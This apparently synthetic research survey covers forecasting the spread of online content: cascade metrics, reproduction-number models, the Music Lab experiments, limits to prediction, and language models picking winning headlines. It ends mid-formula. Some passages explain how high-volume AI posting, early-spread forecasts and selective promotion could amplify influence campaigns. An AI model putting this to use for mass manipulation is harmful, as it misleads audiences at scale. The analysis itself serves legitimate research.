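# Forecasting the virality of AI-generated content, and what it implies for AI-enabled influence

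## What virality means and how it is measured

Virality is the wide spread of online content as people pass it on to one another. The word comes from epidemiology. A post moves from person to person much as a virus does, and up to a point the same mathematics describes both. Advertisers, newsrooms, political campaigns and propagandists have long tried to predict what will spread. AI systems can now produce posts, images and videos in bulk and estimate how an audience will react to each one. Judging how much influence this gives the people who run such systems first requires defining "spread", which researchers use to mean several different things.

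### Cascades, reach and engagement

A cascade is the tree of shares that starts from one post. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) traced these trees for public photos on Facebook. The account that uploads the photo is the root, and each person who shares it branches off the account they shared it from. The size of the cascade is the number of people who share or adopt the content.

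Platforms do not always record who got a post from whom. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) had to infer part of this on Twitter. When a user shared a link without crediting anyone, the researchers assumed it came from the followed account that had posted it most recently. They estimate that their method as a whole identifies the right source about 95% of the time.

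Reach is the number of people who see a piece of content, by whatever route. It is usually far larger than the cascade, because most people who see a post never share it. Few outsiders can measure reach, but González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) were able to in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* because they worked with Meta, Facebook's owner. The guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* defines a view as a post covering at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second, so a reach of one million by this definition includes many people who scrolled straight past. Views also differ from viewers, since someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer.

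Engagement means recorded reactions such as likes, comments, shares and watch time. Platforms care about it because their ranking systems mostly sort posts by how likely a given user is to react. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes how the formulas differ in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. Until 2012 it ranked by clicks, and misleading thumbnails became widespread.

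### Three routes to an audience

Platforms combine three ways of getting content to people. In a broadcast, an account's followers see what it posts. In person-to-person sharing, those followers pass the post to their own followers, and so on. In algorithmic distribution, a recommendation system picks viewers whose past behaviour suggests they will engage with the post, whether or not they follow anyone who posted or shared it.

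Facebook's design in 2020 shows how unequal the first two routes can be. A Page, the type of account that brands, celebrities and news outlets use, could have unlimited followers, while a personal account could have at most 5,000 friends. González-Bailón and colleagues put the average at about 18,000 followers for a Page and 495 friends for a US adult. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, 24.4% of those from Pages got at least 100,000 views, compared with 8.2% of those from personal accounts. But similar proportions passed a million views, 1.8% for Pages and 1.9% for personal accounts.

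The third route has grown fast. In 2021 Facebook said that 57% of the posts people saw came from family and friends, according to Telangana Today's *Facebook now reveals most-viewed content in News Feed* (2021). In the second quarter of 2026, friends' posts made up 20.2% of US Feed views and recommended posts from unconnected accounts made up 36.6%, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). The comparison is rough because the company changed its categories in between, but a US court saw a similar trend. It found that by 2025 friends' content took up 17% of the time people spent on Facebook and 7% on Instagram, as reported in PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. The judge also observed that people now tend to share by private message, in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout With FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals*.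 Public share counts don't include those messages. A video can therefore reach millions of people when hardly anyone has visibly passed it on, so its popularity alone is weak evidence of virality.

### The shape of a cascade

Goel and colleagues wanted a number that would distinguish person-to-person spread from broadcast. Depth, the length of the longest chain of shares, is a poor measure because one long branch on an otherwise flat cascade makes it large. The average distance from the original poster can also mislead when a post travels down a long chain before a celebrity shares it, because most of the sharers are then far from the original poster even though a single account reached nearly all of them. Goel and colleagues chose the average distance between every pair of people in the tree of shares, counted in steps along the branches, and called it structural virality.

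In a star of six people, one person posts and the other five share directly from that post. Of the 15 possible pairs, the five that include the poster are one step apart and the ten made up of two sharers are two steps apart, so the average distance is 25/15, or 1.67. In a chain of six, each person shares from the one before. The distances range from 1 to 5 and add up to 35, so the average is 35/15, or 2.33. The difference grows with the number of people. For n people, the average is 2 − 2/n in a star, which is always below 2, and (n + 1)/3 in a chain. At 100 people, the averages are 1.98 for the star and 33.7 for the chain.

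The measure ignores where a post started, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Go viral or go broadcast?* Suppose an unknown account posts something, one large account shares it, and four people share it from there. The tree is still a six-person star, with the unknown account at the tip of one arm, so it scores 1.67, the same as a plain broadcast. The alternative measure that Zhang and colleagues propose takes the starting point into account and gives this cascade 2.8, against 1 for the plain broadcast. This distinction is useful for studying how obscure accounts get material into wide circulation.

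On Twitter, large cascades were mostly broadcasts. Even image and video cascades with 10,000 or more reposts had a median structural virality below 3. Petitions scored higher, between 7 and 8, perhaps because few very large accounts circulate them. Cascade size had little correlation with structural virality (0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for pictures and videos). *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) finds a similarly weak link on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service.

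Platform rules also affect the shape of a cascade. On Facebook in 2020, posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly, and through longer and narrower chains, than other posts with cascades of the same size. González-Bailón and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Facebook penalised Pages and Groups more than ordinary users for repeated misinformation, so these posts could still spread from person to person.

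### Heavy tails

Most posts get few or no shares. Goel and colleagues followed about 1.2 billion postings of links on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012, and the average cascade had 1.3 members, or three further shares for every ten posts. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 members, and one in 100,000 reached 1,000. Among roughly a billion Facebook posts reshared at least once, 1.2% got 100 or more reshares, and that 1.2% drew 54.5% of the views. Views are also concentrated within single accounts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos get 76% of its views, and its most popular video has on average 64 times the views of its median one.

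Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. Cheng and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of about 2 to their Facebook cascades, which means the chance of exceeding a given size halves each time the size doubles. About half of the cascades that reach 50 shares will reach 100, and about half of those that reach 5,000 will reach 10,000.

Averages are misleading when views are this unevenly distributed. Imagine 1,000 posts, of which 999 get 10 views and one gets a million. The mean is about 1,010 views, which is far from any post's actual count, and without the one hit it would be 10. A forecaster who predicts 10 views every time is right 99.9% of the time but misses the one viral post. Researchers therefore often predict the base-10 logarithm of the count, which shrinks the gap between 10 and a million to the gap between 1 and 6. They also rank posts by percentile or predict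 only whether a post will pass some threshold. Cheng and colleagues predicted whether a cascade would double in size because about half of them do, so always answering "no" would be right only about half the time.

A viral post can reach far more people than a typical post and still account for a tiny share of what people see overall. The most widely seen Facebook post of the second quarter of 2026 had 38.9 million US viewers, but the top 20 posts together made up about 0.03% of US Feed views.

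### What counts as viral

Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for calling a post viral. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty, 2025) lists some of the definitions used for memes: the top 5% of posts by upvotes, other cut-offs from 1% to 25%, or the top 20% by both upvotes and comments. The paper's own score adjusts for community size and reaction speed, and it labels 4.73% of memes viral. A percentile rule labels a fixed share of posts viral every week, even in a week when nothing spreads. Narayanan instead counts a post as viral if it gets more than five times the creator's median engagement.

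Three invented posts show how much hangs on the choice.

| Post | At least 100 shares? | Deep sharing tree? | Over five times the account's usual engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's post with 10,000 direct reshares, normal for that account | Yes | No | No |
| A student's post with 60 reshares through six rounds of friends, where three is usual | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unknown account's video with 50,000 likes, nearly all from recommendations, and 20 reshares | No | No | Yes |

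Only the student's post spread mainly by people passing it on, and it is the smallest of the three. Much of the research on "virality prediction" predicts engagement or popularity instead, and doing well at predicting one of these may be little evidence of doing well at the others.

### A simple model of sharing

Suppose that each share causes R further shares on average. R, the reproduction number, is the number of new people a sharer exposes multiplied by the chance that each of them shares in turn. One post then leads to R shares in the first round, R² in the second, R³ in the third. If R is below 1 the rounds shrink and the total settles at a finite value. Call the expected size of the whole cascade S. The original post counts as one, and each of the R people who share it starts a smaller cascade that also has expected size S. So S = 1 + R × S, which gives

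S = 1/(1 − R).

The expected cascade size is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 20 when R is 0.95. Raising R by 0.05 adds about 0.2 to the expected size if R starts at 0.5, but 10 if it starts at 0.9. A small gain in a post's shareability therefore matters most when its R is already close to 1. If R is 1 or more, the expected size has no limit, and in the model a cascade that takes hold keeps growing until it runs out of people.

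An advertiser with a mailing list can start with N people instead of one and expect to reach about N/(1 − R), a formula given in Harvard Business Review's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007). The longer version of the same title by Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) includes counts from campaigns of the mid-2000s, none of which got R above 1.

| Campaign | Starting audience | Total reached | Gain | R |
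|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide Coldwater detergent | 960,954 | 1,001,633 | 1.04 | 0.041 |
| Gun-control petition | 22,582 | 54,172 | 2.4 | 0.583 |
| Hurricane Katrina benefit | 7,064 | 30,608 | 4.3 | 0.769 |
| Best of seven web adverts | 4,073 | 144,161 | 35 | 0.972 |

One agency placed all seven adverts on the same news site in the same week. Their R ranged from 0.508 to 0.972, and the best one got nearly three times as many extra views as the other six combined.

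Each R in the table is the value that makes the formula match the total, so these figures illustrate the formula but do not test it. The round-by-round counts are a better test, and in them R is not constant. In the Tide campaign, each person in the starting audience brought in an average of 0.036 others, each person in the next round 0.14, and each in the round after that 0.19. People who join because a friend wrote to them may be keener than people on a company's mailing list. They may also know more people. *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011) analyses email campaigns in which those who passed a message on had more contacts on average than those who started the chains.

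The formula also gives only an average. If shares arrive at random (following a Poisson distribution), about 41% of posts with R = 0.9 get no shares, even though the expected cascade size is 10. Someone who posts in bulk can therefore benefit from raising the average R of their posts without being good at predicting which ones will take off.

A more serious omission is that audiences differ in size. The average cascade size on Twitter, 1.3, corresponds to an R of about 0.23. If every post had that R and every account had a similar following, cascades of 100 would practically never happen, but one in 4,000 reached that size. Goel and colleagues matched the data much more closely by simulating sharing on a network of 25 million accounts, a few of which had enormous followings. With an R of about 0.5, the simulation roughly reproduced how often large cascades occur and how viral they are on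 average, but not the full variety of their shapes. In this model, a weakly contagious post grows large by reaching an account with a large following.

The basic formula also leaves out overlapping audiences, the effect of repeated exposure, and the platform itself. A recommender can show a post to people who didn't get it from a sharer, so views can climb while R stays near zero. A platform can also limit a post's reach. In one of Narayanan's simulations, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post in their feeds barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. The exact numbers depend on the simulated network, but the sudden drop shows the same sensitivity around R = 1, in this case as R falls from above 1.

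### From forecast to influence

For AI to turn any of this into influence, several steps have to succeed in order. First, someone has to forecast how content will do, either before posting it or from the first reactions, and there are firm limits to how well this can be done. An AI system then has to optimise the content by using the forecast to choose or rewrite it. The optimised content has to reach more people on a real platform than it otherwise would have, while competitors are optimising theirs too. Finally, it has to change what those people believe or do, and a single message often has little effect. AI developers and governments that want to know whether a model is dangerous in this respect need to test it on each step, because a model may be good at one and useless at the next.

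## How well spread can be forecast before and after posting

Forecasting how far a post will spread is much easier once people have started reacting to it. A forecast made before posting can use only the content, the account and the context, while a later one can also use the first minutes or hours of reactions. Research papers call both "prediction", which is one reason some report that virality is predictable and others that it isn't.

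### The same songs in eight worlds

Forecasts of hits are hard to judge because nobody can rerun history to check whether a song that topped the charts would do so again from the same start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same artificial music market eight times. On their website, Music Lab, visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Between October 2004 and March 2005 it drew 14,341 participants, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers and young adults.

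The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else entered one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. The experiment used the independent group's choices to measure quality, meaning how much this audience liked a song without seeing what others had picked. If quality alone decided success, the songs would have ranked nearly the same in all eight worlds.

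The charts in the eight worlds differed a good deal. Songs that the independent group loved seldom flopped and songs it disliked seldom won, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

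*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the results alongside its own reanalysis. Inequality here is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets nearly all of them. Unpredictability is the average difference between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. For the independent group, the researchers split the participants in two and compared the halves.

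| | Inequality, independent group | Inequality, eight worlds | Unpredictability, independent group | Unpredictability, eight worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Column sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

A gap of 1.3 percentage points is more than half the average share, which is 2.1% with 48 songs. In the second run, the average song got about 21 downloads per world, and a song's count typically differed by about 13 between worlds.

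Some of this is small-sample noise, which is why even the two halves of the independent group disagree. To check how much, Krumme and colleagues simulated the experiment with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500. Unpredictability fell to about 1% of its earlier level when download counts were hidden, but only from 1.2 points to 0.8 when they were visible. A larger audience therefore averages out the noise when people choose independently, but most of the effect of early chance remains when they can see each other's choices.

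The reanalysis also suggests how this happens. Download counts affected which songs people tried, but after hearing a song, people decided whether to download it according to their own taste. A song with a few lucky early downloads therefore got more listeners, some of whom downloaded it, and the higher count brought in more listeners. People also clicked more on songs at the top of the column, even when the order was random. Part of the extra unpredictability in the second run may therefore come from the ranking, which put the early leaders at the top.

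Later experiments differ on how strong social influence is. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), a variation on Music Lab that used AI-generated images instead of songs, lists several of them. Hogg and Lerman found that position had twice the effect of social influence, and one repeat of the Music Lab design found no evidence of social influence.

Salganik and colleagues suggested that experts fail to pick hits because people's choices depend on other people's choices, and that no amount of skill or information about the songs can overcome this. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) disputes part of this with a mathematical model of the same kind of market. In the model, if the site ranks songs by quality instead of by downloads, the best song eventually takes the whole market, and social influence helps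 it get there, which makes the result more predictable. The proof assumes that the site knows each song's quality, which real platforms can only estimate, but it shows that unpredictability depends partly on how a platform ranks items.

### The case for a ceiling

Music Lab shows that chance matters, but not how much of the spread on a real network is due to chance. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) tried to measure this on Twitter. The paper distinguishes two reasons a forecast can miss. The first is that the forecaster lacks data or a good enough model. The second is that the same post from the same account, under the same conditions, would get a different number of retweets each time. Better data and models reduce only the first kind of error.

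Their yardstick was the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the forecasts) / (variance of the actual cascade sizes).

R², which is unrelated to the reproduction number R, measures how accurate forecasts are. A forecaster who always predicts the overall average scores 0, and one who is always exactly right scores 1. The best possible model would score 1 if success depended only on stable qualities of the post and the account, and 0 if success were pure luck.

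Martin and colleagues collected the tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language sites. After removing spam, they had 852 million tweets from 51 million users, and they tracked retweets until the end of March. Fewer than 3% of the tweets got ten or more retweets. They trained their models on tweets from the first three weeks and tested them on tweets from the last week, so the models had to predict retweets for a later period, as in real forecasting.

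The content features were the linked site, its subject category, its topic, the time of the tweet and a spam score. Even combined with the average number of retweets the same link had previously received, they explained well under 5% of the variance. Basic facts about the account, such as its age and number of followers, explained nearly 20%. Adding the average number of retweets on the account's last 200 tweets raised this to 42%, or 48% on a smaller set of tweets with data for every feature. Once the model included the account's past success, adding content features made no appreciable difference. Past success alone explained almost as much as all the features combined.

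The study shows that someone who knows how an account usually performs learns little more from the topic and source of its next link. This doesn't mean that content hardly matters, because the features left out how the tweet was worded and whether it was funny. Language models can read a post in full, so forecasters built on them might pick up some of what these features missed. An account's past success also partly reflects its content. An account that regularly posts good jokes gets more retweets, and the model counts this as an effect of the account.

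Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variance is due to chance, because adding more features stopped improving their predictions. That alone is weak evidence, since every feature they tried may have missed the same thing. So they also ran simulations in which a forecaster could know everything except the outcomes of chance events. They built an artificial network of 7 million accounts with a distribution of followers like Twitter's, and gave each post a value of R. Then they ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting accounts and 800 values of R, 8 billion in all. Differences among the 1,000 cascades for the same combination could only come from chance.

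When every post had the same R, in the range of 0.2 to 0.3 that best fits Twitter, knowing the starting account explained 93% of the variance. When R instead varied from post to post, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 15% of that average, the share explained fell to 60%, even though the forecaster still knew the exact R of every post. Variation in R gives a well-informed forecaster more information to use, but it also produces more posts with a high R, whose cascades are both larger and more erratic.

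Real forecasters don't know R exactly either. In a version where every post had an R of 0.3, the share explained was 80% when estimates of R were typically off by 20%, and below 60% when they were typically off by 30%. Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably not far above the 48% they reached.

The general argument is convincing, but the number is much less certain. The simulation has no recommendation system, clusters of friends or competition for attention, and the researchers expect a more realistic model to give somewhat different limits. Ormerod and Evans (2010), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, simulated a different process, in which people adopt something once a large enough proportion of their contacts have. A few facts known near the start explained between 32% and 46% of the variance in cascade size on average, depending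 on the type of network. The best predictor was how easily the first adopters' contacts could be swayed. How many contacts the first adopters had made little difference, whereas follower counts were among the better predictors on Twitter.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on the error metric. Squared error gives a few giant cascades most of the weight. Missing one by 100,000 retweets counts as much as missing a million others by 100 each, so a model can score badly and still rank ordinary posts well by how far they spread. It can also be right on average. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study, by Bakshy and colleagues, whose model explained only 34% of the variance in individual cascades, although its average forecasts explained 98% of the variance in average outcomes. Such forecasts are very useful to someone who posts thousands of times, even though they are little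 help in predicting whether one particular post will take off.

### Emotion, outrage and negative headlines

Other research examines which kinds of content people share more. Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, studied nearly 7,000 New York Times articles and the newspaper's most-emailed list. Articles that provoked one standard deviation more anger or awe were about a third more likely to make the list, while sadder articles were less likely to make it. Berger and Milkman suggest that people share when they are agitated or excited, whether the feeling is pleasant or not, and that sadness tends to make people passive.

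Political content shows larger effects. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that carried both moral judgement and emotion was associated with about 20% more retweets. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word that referred to the opposing political side was associated with 67% higher odds of a post being shared.

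Both of these results are correlations. Posts full of moral outrage may also concern bigger news or come from accounts with angrier followers, and statistical controls only partly correct for this. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) tested the moral-language result more strictly, by checking whether counting moral-emotional words helps to predict retweets in data the model has not seen. Counting those words did no better than counting the letters X, Y and Z, a deliberately absurd comparison. A later meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel still found a positive average effect, though it was smaller than in the original study.

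Experiments can show causation, not just correlation. The website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story on randomly chosen readers, and *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by a relative 2.3%, for example from 1% to 1.023%. The study measured clicks, and people may click on a gloomy headline without wanting to share the story.

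In other settings, the tone of the words doesn't help predict spread. Cheng and colleagues counted the positive, negative and social words in the captions of Facebook photos. Predictions of which cascades would grow based on these counts were 49% to 52% accurate, no better than chance. Among the Reddit memes that Dogan and colleagues collected, longer captions and nostalgic or positive titles were associated with virality, but so were offensive and political themes. Videos went viral nearly three times as often as images and GIFs. What people share evidently depends on the community and the format, so an effect found in political tweets may not hold for memes.

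An effect that is almost useless for forecasting a single post can still add many shares across a large number of posts. Suppose that angry posts average 1.2 shares and calm ones 1.0, that an account posts equal numbers of both, and that share counts have a standard deviation of 10. Whether a post is angry then explains about 0.01% of the variance in shares. But if the anger causes the difference, a million angry posts will get about 200,000 more shares than a million calm ones.

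### Forecasts from early spread

Music Lab's charts are easier to forecast once an experiment is under way, because a song's lead itself attracts listeners, so songs that get ahead tend to stay ahead. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) uses the Music Lab data to identify winners, and their eventual market shares, very early in each world. Ormerod and Evans describe an analysis of the same data by Colbaugh and colleagues, who found that social influence can make outcomes more predictable at this stage even though it makes them less predictable at the start.

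Cheng and colleagues tested whether their model could predict if a cascade of reshares on a social network that had already reached some size k would double. About half of such cascades do, so the researchers could test the model fairly without including extra big hits, which would have made the sample unlike any real network.

The researchers used photos uploaded to Facebook in June 2013. The main test covered 150,572 photos with at least five reshares, and they gave the model information from only the first five reshares of each. They also tested each type of information on its own.

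| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of the first views and reshares | 78.0% |
| Who the resharers were, and how many people saw their posts | 73.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Shape of the cascade and links among the resharers | 67.1% |
| The original poster and the photo's early views | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

The speed of resharing was the best predictor of growth. Cascades whose first reshares came quickly were more likely to double, and the pace between the later of the five reshares was more informative than the pace between the earlier ones. Cascades also grew more often when they began with several people resharing the original directly than when they began as a chain. Forecasts were over 80% accurate for photos from Pages, compared with just under 70% for photos from ordinary users.

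Predictions became more accurate as cascades grew. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten, even though this meant predicting further ahead. The photo's content mattered less and less, while timing remained useful throughout. However, the first few reshares were less useful for predicting the size of the biggest cascades, and among photos that got at least 1,000 reshares, they were a poor guide to which would spread further.

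Facebook also provided a natural counterpart to Music Lab, because different people often upload the same photo. Cheng and colleagues found 983 groups of identical photos, with 38,073 cascades between them. As in Music Lab, the same content varied widely in popularity. In a typical group, one or a few uploads got many reshares and the rest got few (the average Gini coefficient was 0.79). But given the early spread of ten uploads from the same group, the researchers' model identified the one that would be reshared most almost half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing. So spread can be hard to forecast before posting and still be fairly predictable soon afterwards.

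### A model that runs on timing

Many forecasts from early spread use a self-exciting point process, also called a Hawkes process. It treats shares as events in time, each of which temporarily raises the chance of more. A well-known version for Twitter is SEISMIC, which Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues published in 2015. In it the expected rate of new retweets at time t is

λ(t) = p(t) × Σ nᵢ φ(t − tᵢ).

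The sum runs over the original tweet and every retweet so far, where tᵢ is when each one appeared and nᵢ is how many followers the account that posted it has. The function φ describes how long people take to react. It is high for the first few minutes after a tweet, then falls over hours or days. The factor p(t) is how infectious the tweet is at time t, and the model estimates it from the retweets so far. The smaller the audience that produced a given number of retweets, the higher the estimate of p.

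A simpler case shows how this becomes a forecast. Suppose that every account has the same number of followers and that infectiousness stays constant. Each share then causes R further shares on average, spread over time according to φ. After a while, some of the shares that an existing post will cause have arrived and the rest are still to come. Let w be the number of existing posts, each weighted by the fraction of its reactions still to come. The existing posts will then cause R × w more shares directly, and each of these will start a cascade of its own, with an expected size of 1/(1 − R). So

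expected final size = current size + R × w / (1 − R).

For example, a cascade might have reached a size of 50, with R estimated at 0.8 from experience with similar posts. If the shares are so recent that half of all reactions to them are still to come, w is 25 and the expected final size is 50 + 0.8 × 25/0.2 = 150. If the shares are older and only a tenth of reactions are still to come, w is 5 and the expected final size is 70. Timing mattered so much in the Facebook study because cascades of the same current size can differ this much in how far they still have to grow.

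As in the basic model, small errors in R greatly change the forecast when R is close to 1. In the example with recent shares, raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the expected size from 150 to 275. The formula doesn't work when the estimate of R is 1 or more, which is most likely for the posts with the best chance of becoming hits.

### Growth is easier to predict than hits

These results may be less impressive than they sound. A photo that goes from five reshares to ten has doubled, but it is still far from viral. It would have to double about ten times to go from five reshares to 5,000. The sample also excluded photos with fewer than five reshares, and on most networks nearly all posts fall below that threshold.

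*Toward Order-of-Magnitude Cascade Prediction* (Guo, Shaabani and colleagues, 2015) took on a harder task, predicting which Weibo posts with 50 reposts would go on to reach 500. Of 13,285 such posts, only 208 (1.6%) did, far fewer than the one in ten that Facebook's power law would suggest. The model ignored content and used the speed of reposting and the range of communities that the reposters and their contacts belonged to. It found 52% of the posts that reached 500, and 69% of the posts it picked were correct. At those rates, it would pick about 157 posts, 108 of them correctly, and miss the other 100 that reached 500.

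For such a rare outcome this is a good result, although the model was trained and tested on posts from the same month, with no later period held back for testing. Much of the improvement came from waiting until posts had 50 reposts. Roughly one in 10,000 of all the posts in the data reached 500 reposts, compared with one in 64 of those that already had 50. The model then raised the chance to about two in three. Predicting hits is harder than predicting growth, but early spread does help to pick out real hits. There is often time to act on it, because the viral posts in this study took about 18 hours on average to become viral.

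Dogan and colleagues' study of Reddit memes from 2025 shows how forecast accuracy changes from hour to hour. They tracked 46,578 memes in 25 communities, trained their models on memes posted up to mid-May and tested them on those from the second half of the month. Their main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the proportion of flagged memes that are actually viral, averaged as the threshold for flagging is lowered to catch more of the viral ones. Since about 5% of the memes were viral, random guessing would score about 0.05 and a perfect model 1.

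| Time since posting | Score of the best model |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.43 |
| 1 hour | 0.54 |
| 2 hours | 0.65 |
| 4 hours | 0.72 |
| 7 hours | 0.80 |

Models that used only the content did far worse, scoring at most 0.13. These included neural networks trained on the text and images, and simpler models that used descriptions written by Google's Gemini. A model that used only information about the author, the community and the post's movement through Reddit's rankings scored 0.35 after two hours, while one that used only early engagement scored 0.54. The best model relied mostly on the author, community and ranking information at 30 minutes, and mostly on engagement by seven hours.

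The rise from 0.43 to 0.80 overstates how much the model's forecasting improves. The Reddit target is fixed, so after seven hours a meme has already collected part of the engagement that will decide whether it counts as viral. Cheng and colleagues instead raised the target as a cascade grew, so that there was always as much growth left to predict as had already happened. The Reddit study's definition of viral also includes the speed of early engagement, which the model uses as a predictor. That engagement consists mainly of upvotes and comments, so the study measures popularity more than sharing.

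The low score for content also deserves some caution, because the neural networks in the comparison are old and Gemini only labelled the memes and made no forecasts. Still, the result fits the Facebook and Twitter studies. In all three, knowing who posted something or how people first reacted to it helped forecasts much more than any description of the content available to the researchers.

### Promoting what takes off

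Early spread can't help anyone decide what to make, because it can be measured only after posting. Martin and colleagues summarize forecasts based on it as "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today." For example, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings, but a studio can't use it to choose a script. Most people who ask for predictions of virality want to know which properties lead to success, and only a forecast made before posting can show this.

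Someone who can post many items cheaply doesn't need to know in advance which will succeed. They can post them all, watch the first reactions, and put their money or their largest accounts behind the few that take off. Martin and colleagues note that marketers can already adjust their promotion midway like this. In the Weibo study, a promoter who chose 157 of the 13,285 posts at random would expect two or three of them to reach 500 reposts, compared with 108 if they followed the model's picks.

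That comparison overstates the strategy's benefit, because posts that were going to succeed anyway may not need promotion. The strategy should be judged by how much difference the promotion makes. By the N/(1 − R) formula, 10,000 new sharers lead to an expected total of 20,000 if a post's R is 0.5, but 100,000 if it is 0.9. Early reactions help to tell these posts apart. The calculation assumes that the new people are as keen as the earlier ones, but they may well be less keen, especially if the post has already reached most of the people who would enjoy it.

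Whether an early lead is deserved may not matter much. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a sequel to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the charts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though not for the market as a whole. A promoter can therefore still prolong the lead of a post that got lucky in its first hour, at least for a while. Platforms can do the same on a larger scale. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) contrasts sites that rank songs by past downloads with an algorithm that estimates each song's quality and appeal and orders the list to maximize downloads.

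The strategy depends on volume because most posts never produce a signal worth acting on. In Martin and colleagues' data, fewer than 30 in every 1,000 links got at least ten retweets. Goel and colleagues found that about one Twitter cascade in 4,000 reached 100 members. At that rate, 100 posts would have a 2.5% chance of producing at least one cascade that large, and 10,000 posts would have a 92% chance. AI makes it cheaper to produce 10,000 posts, and it can help choose among variants before any are posted.

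## Language models as forecasters of virality

Someone choosing among variants of a post before publishing needs a forecast based on the content. Older studies used crude content features, which gave poor forecasts. A language model can read the whole post, and it may have learned something from its training text about what people click on and share.

Researchers use language models as forecasters in four ways. They can ask a model which of two posts will do better. They can fine-tune it, or train it further, on records of how earlier posts did. For images and videos, they can have one model describe the content in words and another make a forecast from the description. Or they can simulate an audience by prompting a model to react as many different people and adding up the reactions.

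### Headlines tested on random readers

The archive of Upworthy's randomised headline tests from 2013 to 2015 offers an unusually clean test. About 3,000 readers typically saw each headline. All the headlines in a test had the same account, story and timing, so those factors can't explain why one got more clicks than another.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 of these tests. GPT-3.5 was no better than guessing at picking the headline with the most clicks. GPT-4 was right 38% of the time, or 40% after seeing two solved examples. The paper reports 33% for guessing, but its tests had 4.4 headlines on average, which suggests about 25%. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 46.9%. Survey respondents who saw pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates did not do significantly better than chance.

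Jung and An (2026) tried newer models in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. They trained on experiments from before October 2014 and tested on later ones, using the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each experiment. This gave 2,892 pairs, on which random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Correct winner |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked directly | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier using word frequencies | 69.4% |
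| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar solved pairs | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked directly | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier using sentence embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on clicks | 86.5–87.4% |

Opus 5.5, a large 2026 model from Anthropic, did slightly worse than a simple classifier that used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). When it reasoned for longer and took the majority of five votes, it matched the classifier on a subset of 600 pairs. A fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points. Larger prompted models do better than smaller ones, so future models may close some of this gap. In a slightly different version of the test, Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 scored 61% and the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 scored 68%.

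One of the fine-tuning methods separates the appeal of the headline from the appeal of the story. It predicts that

click rate = σ(a + s),

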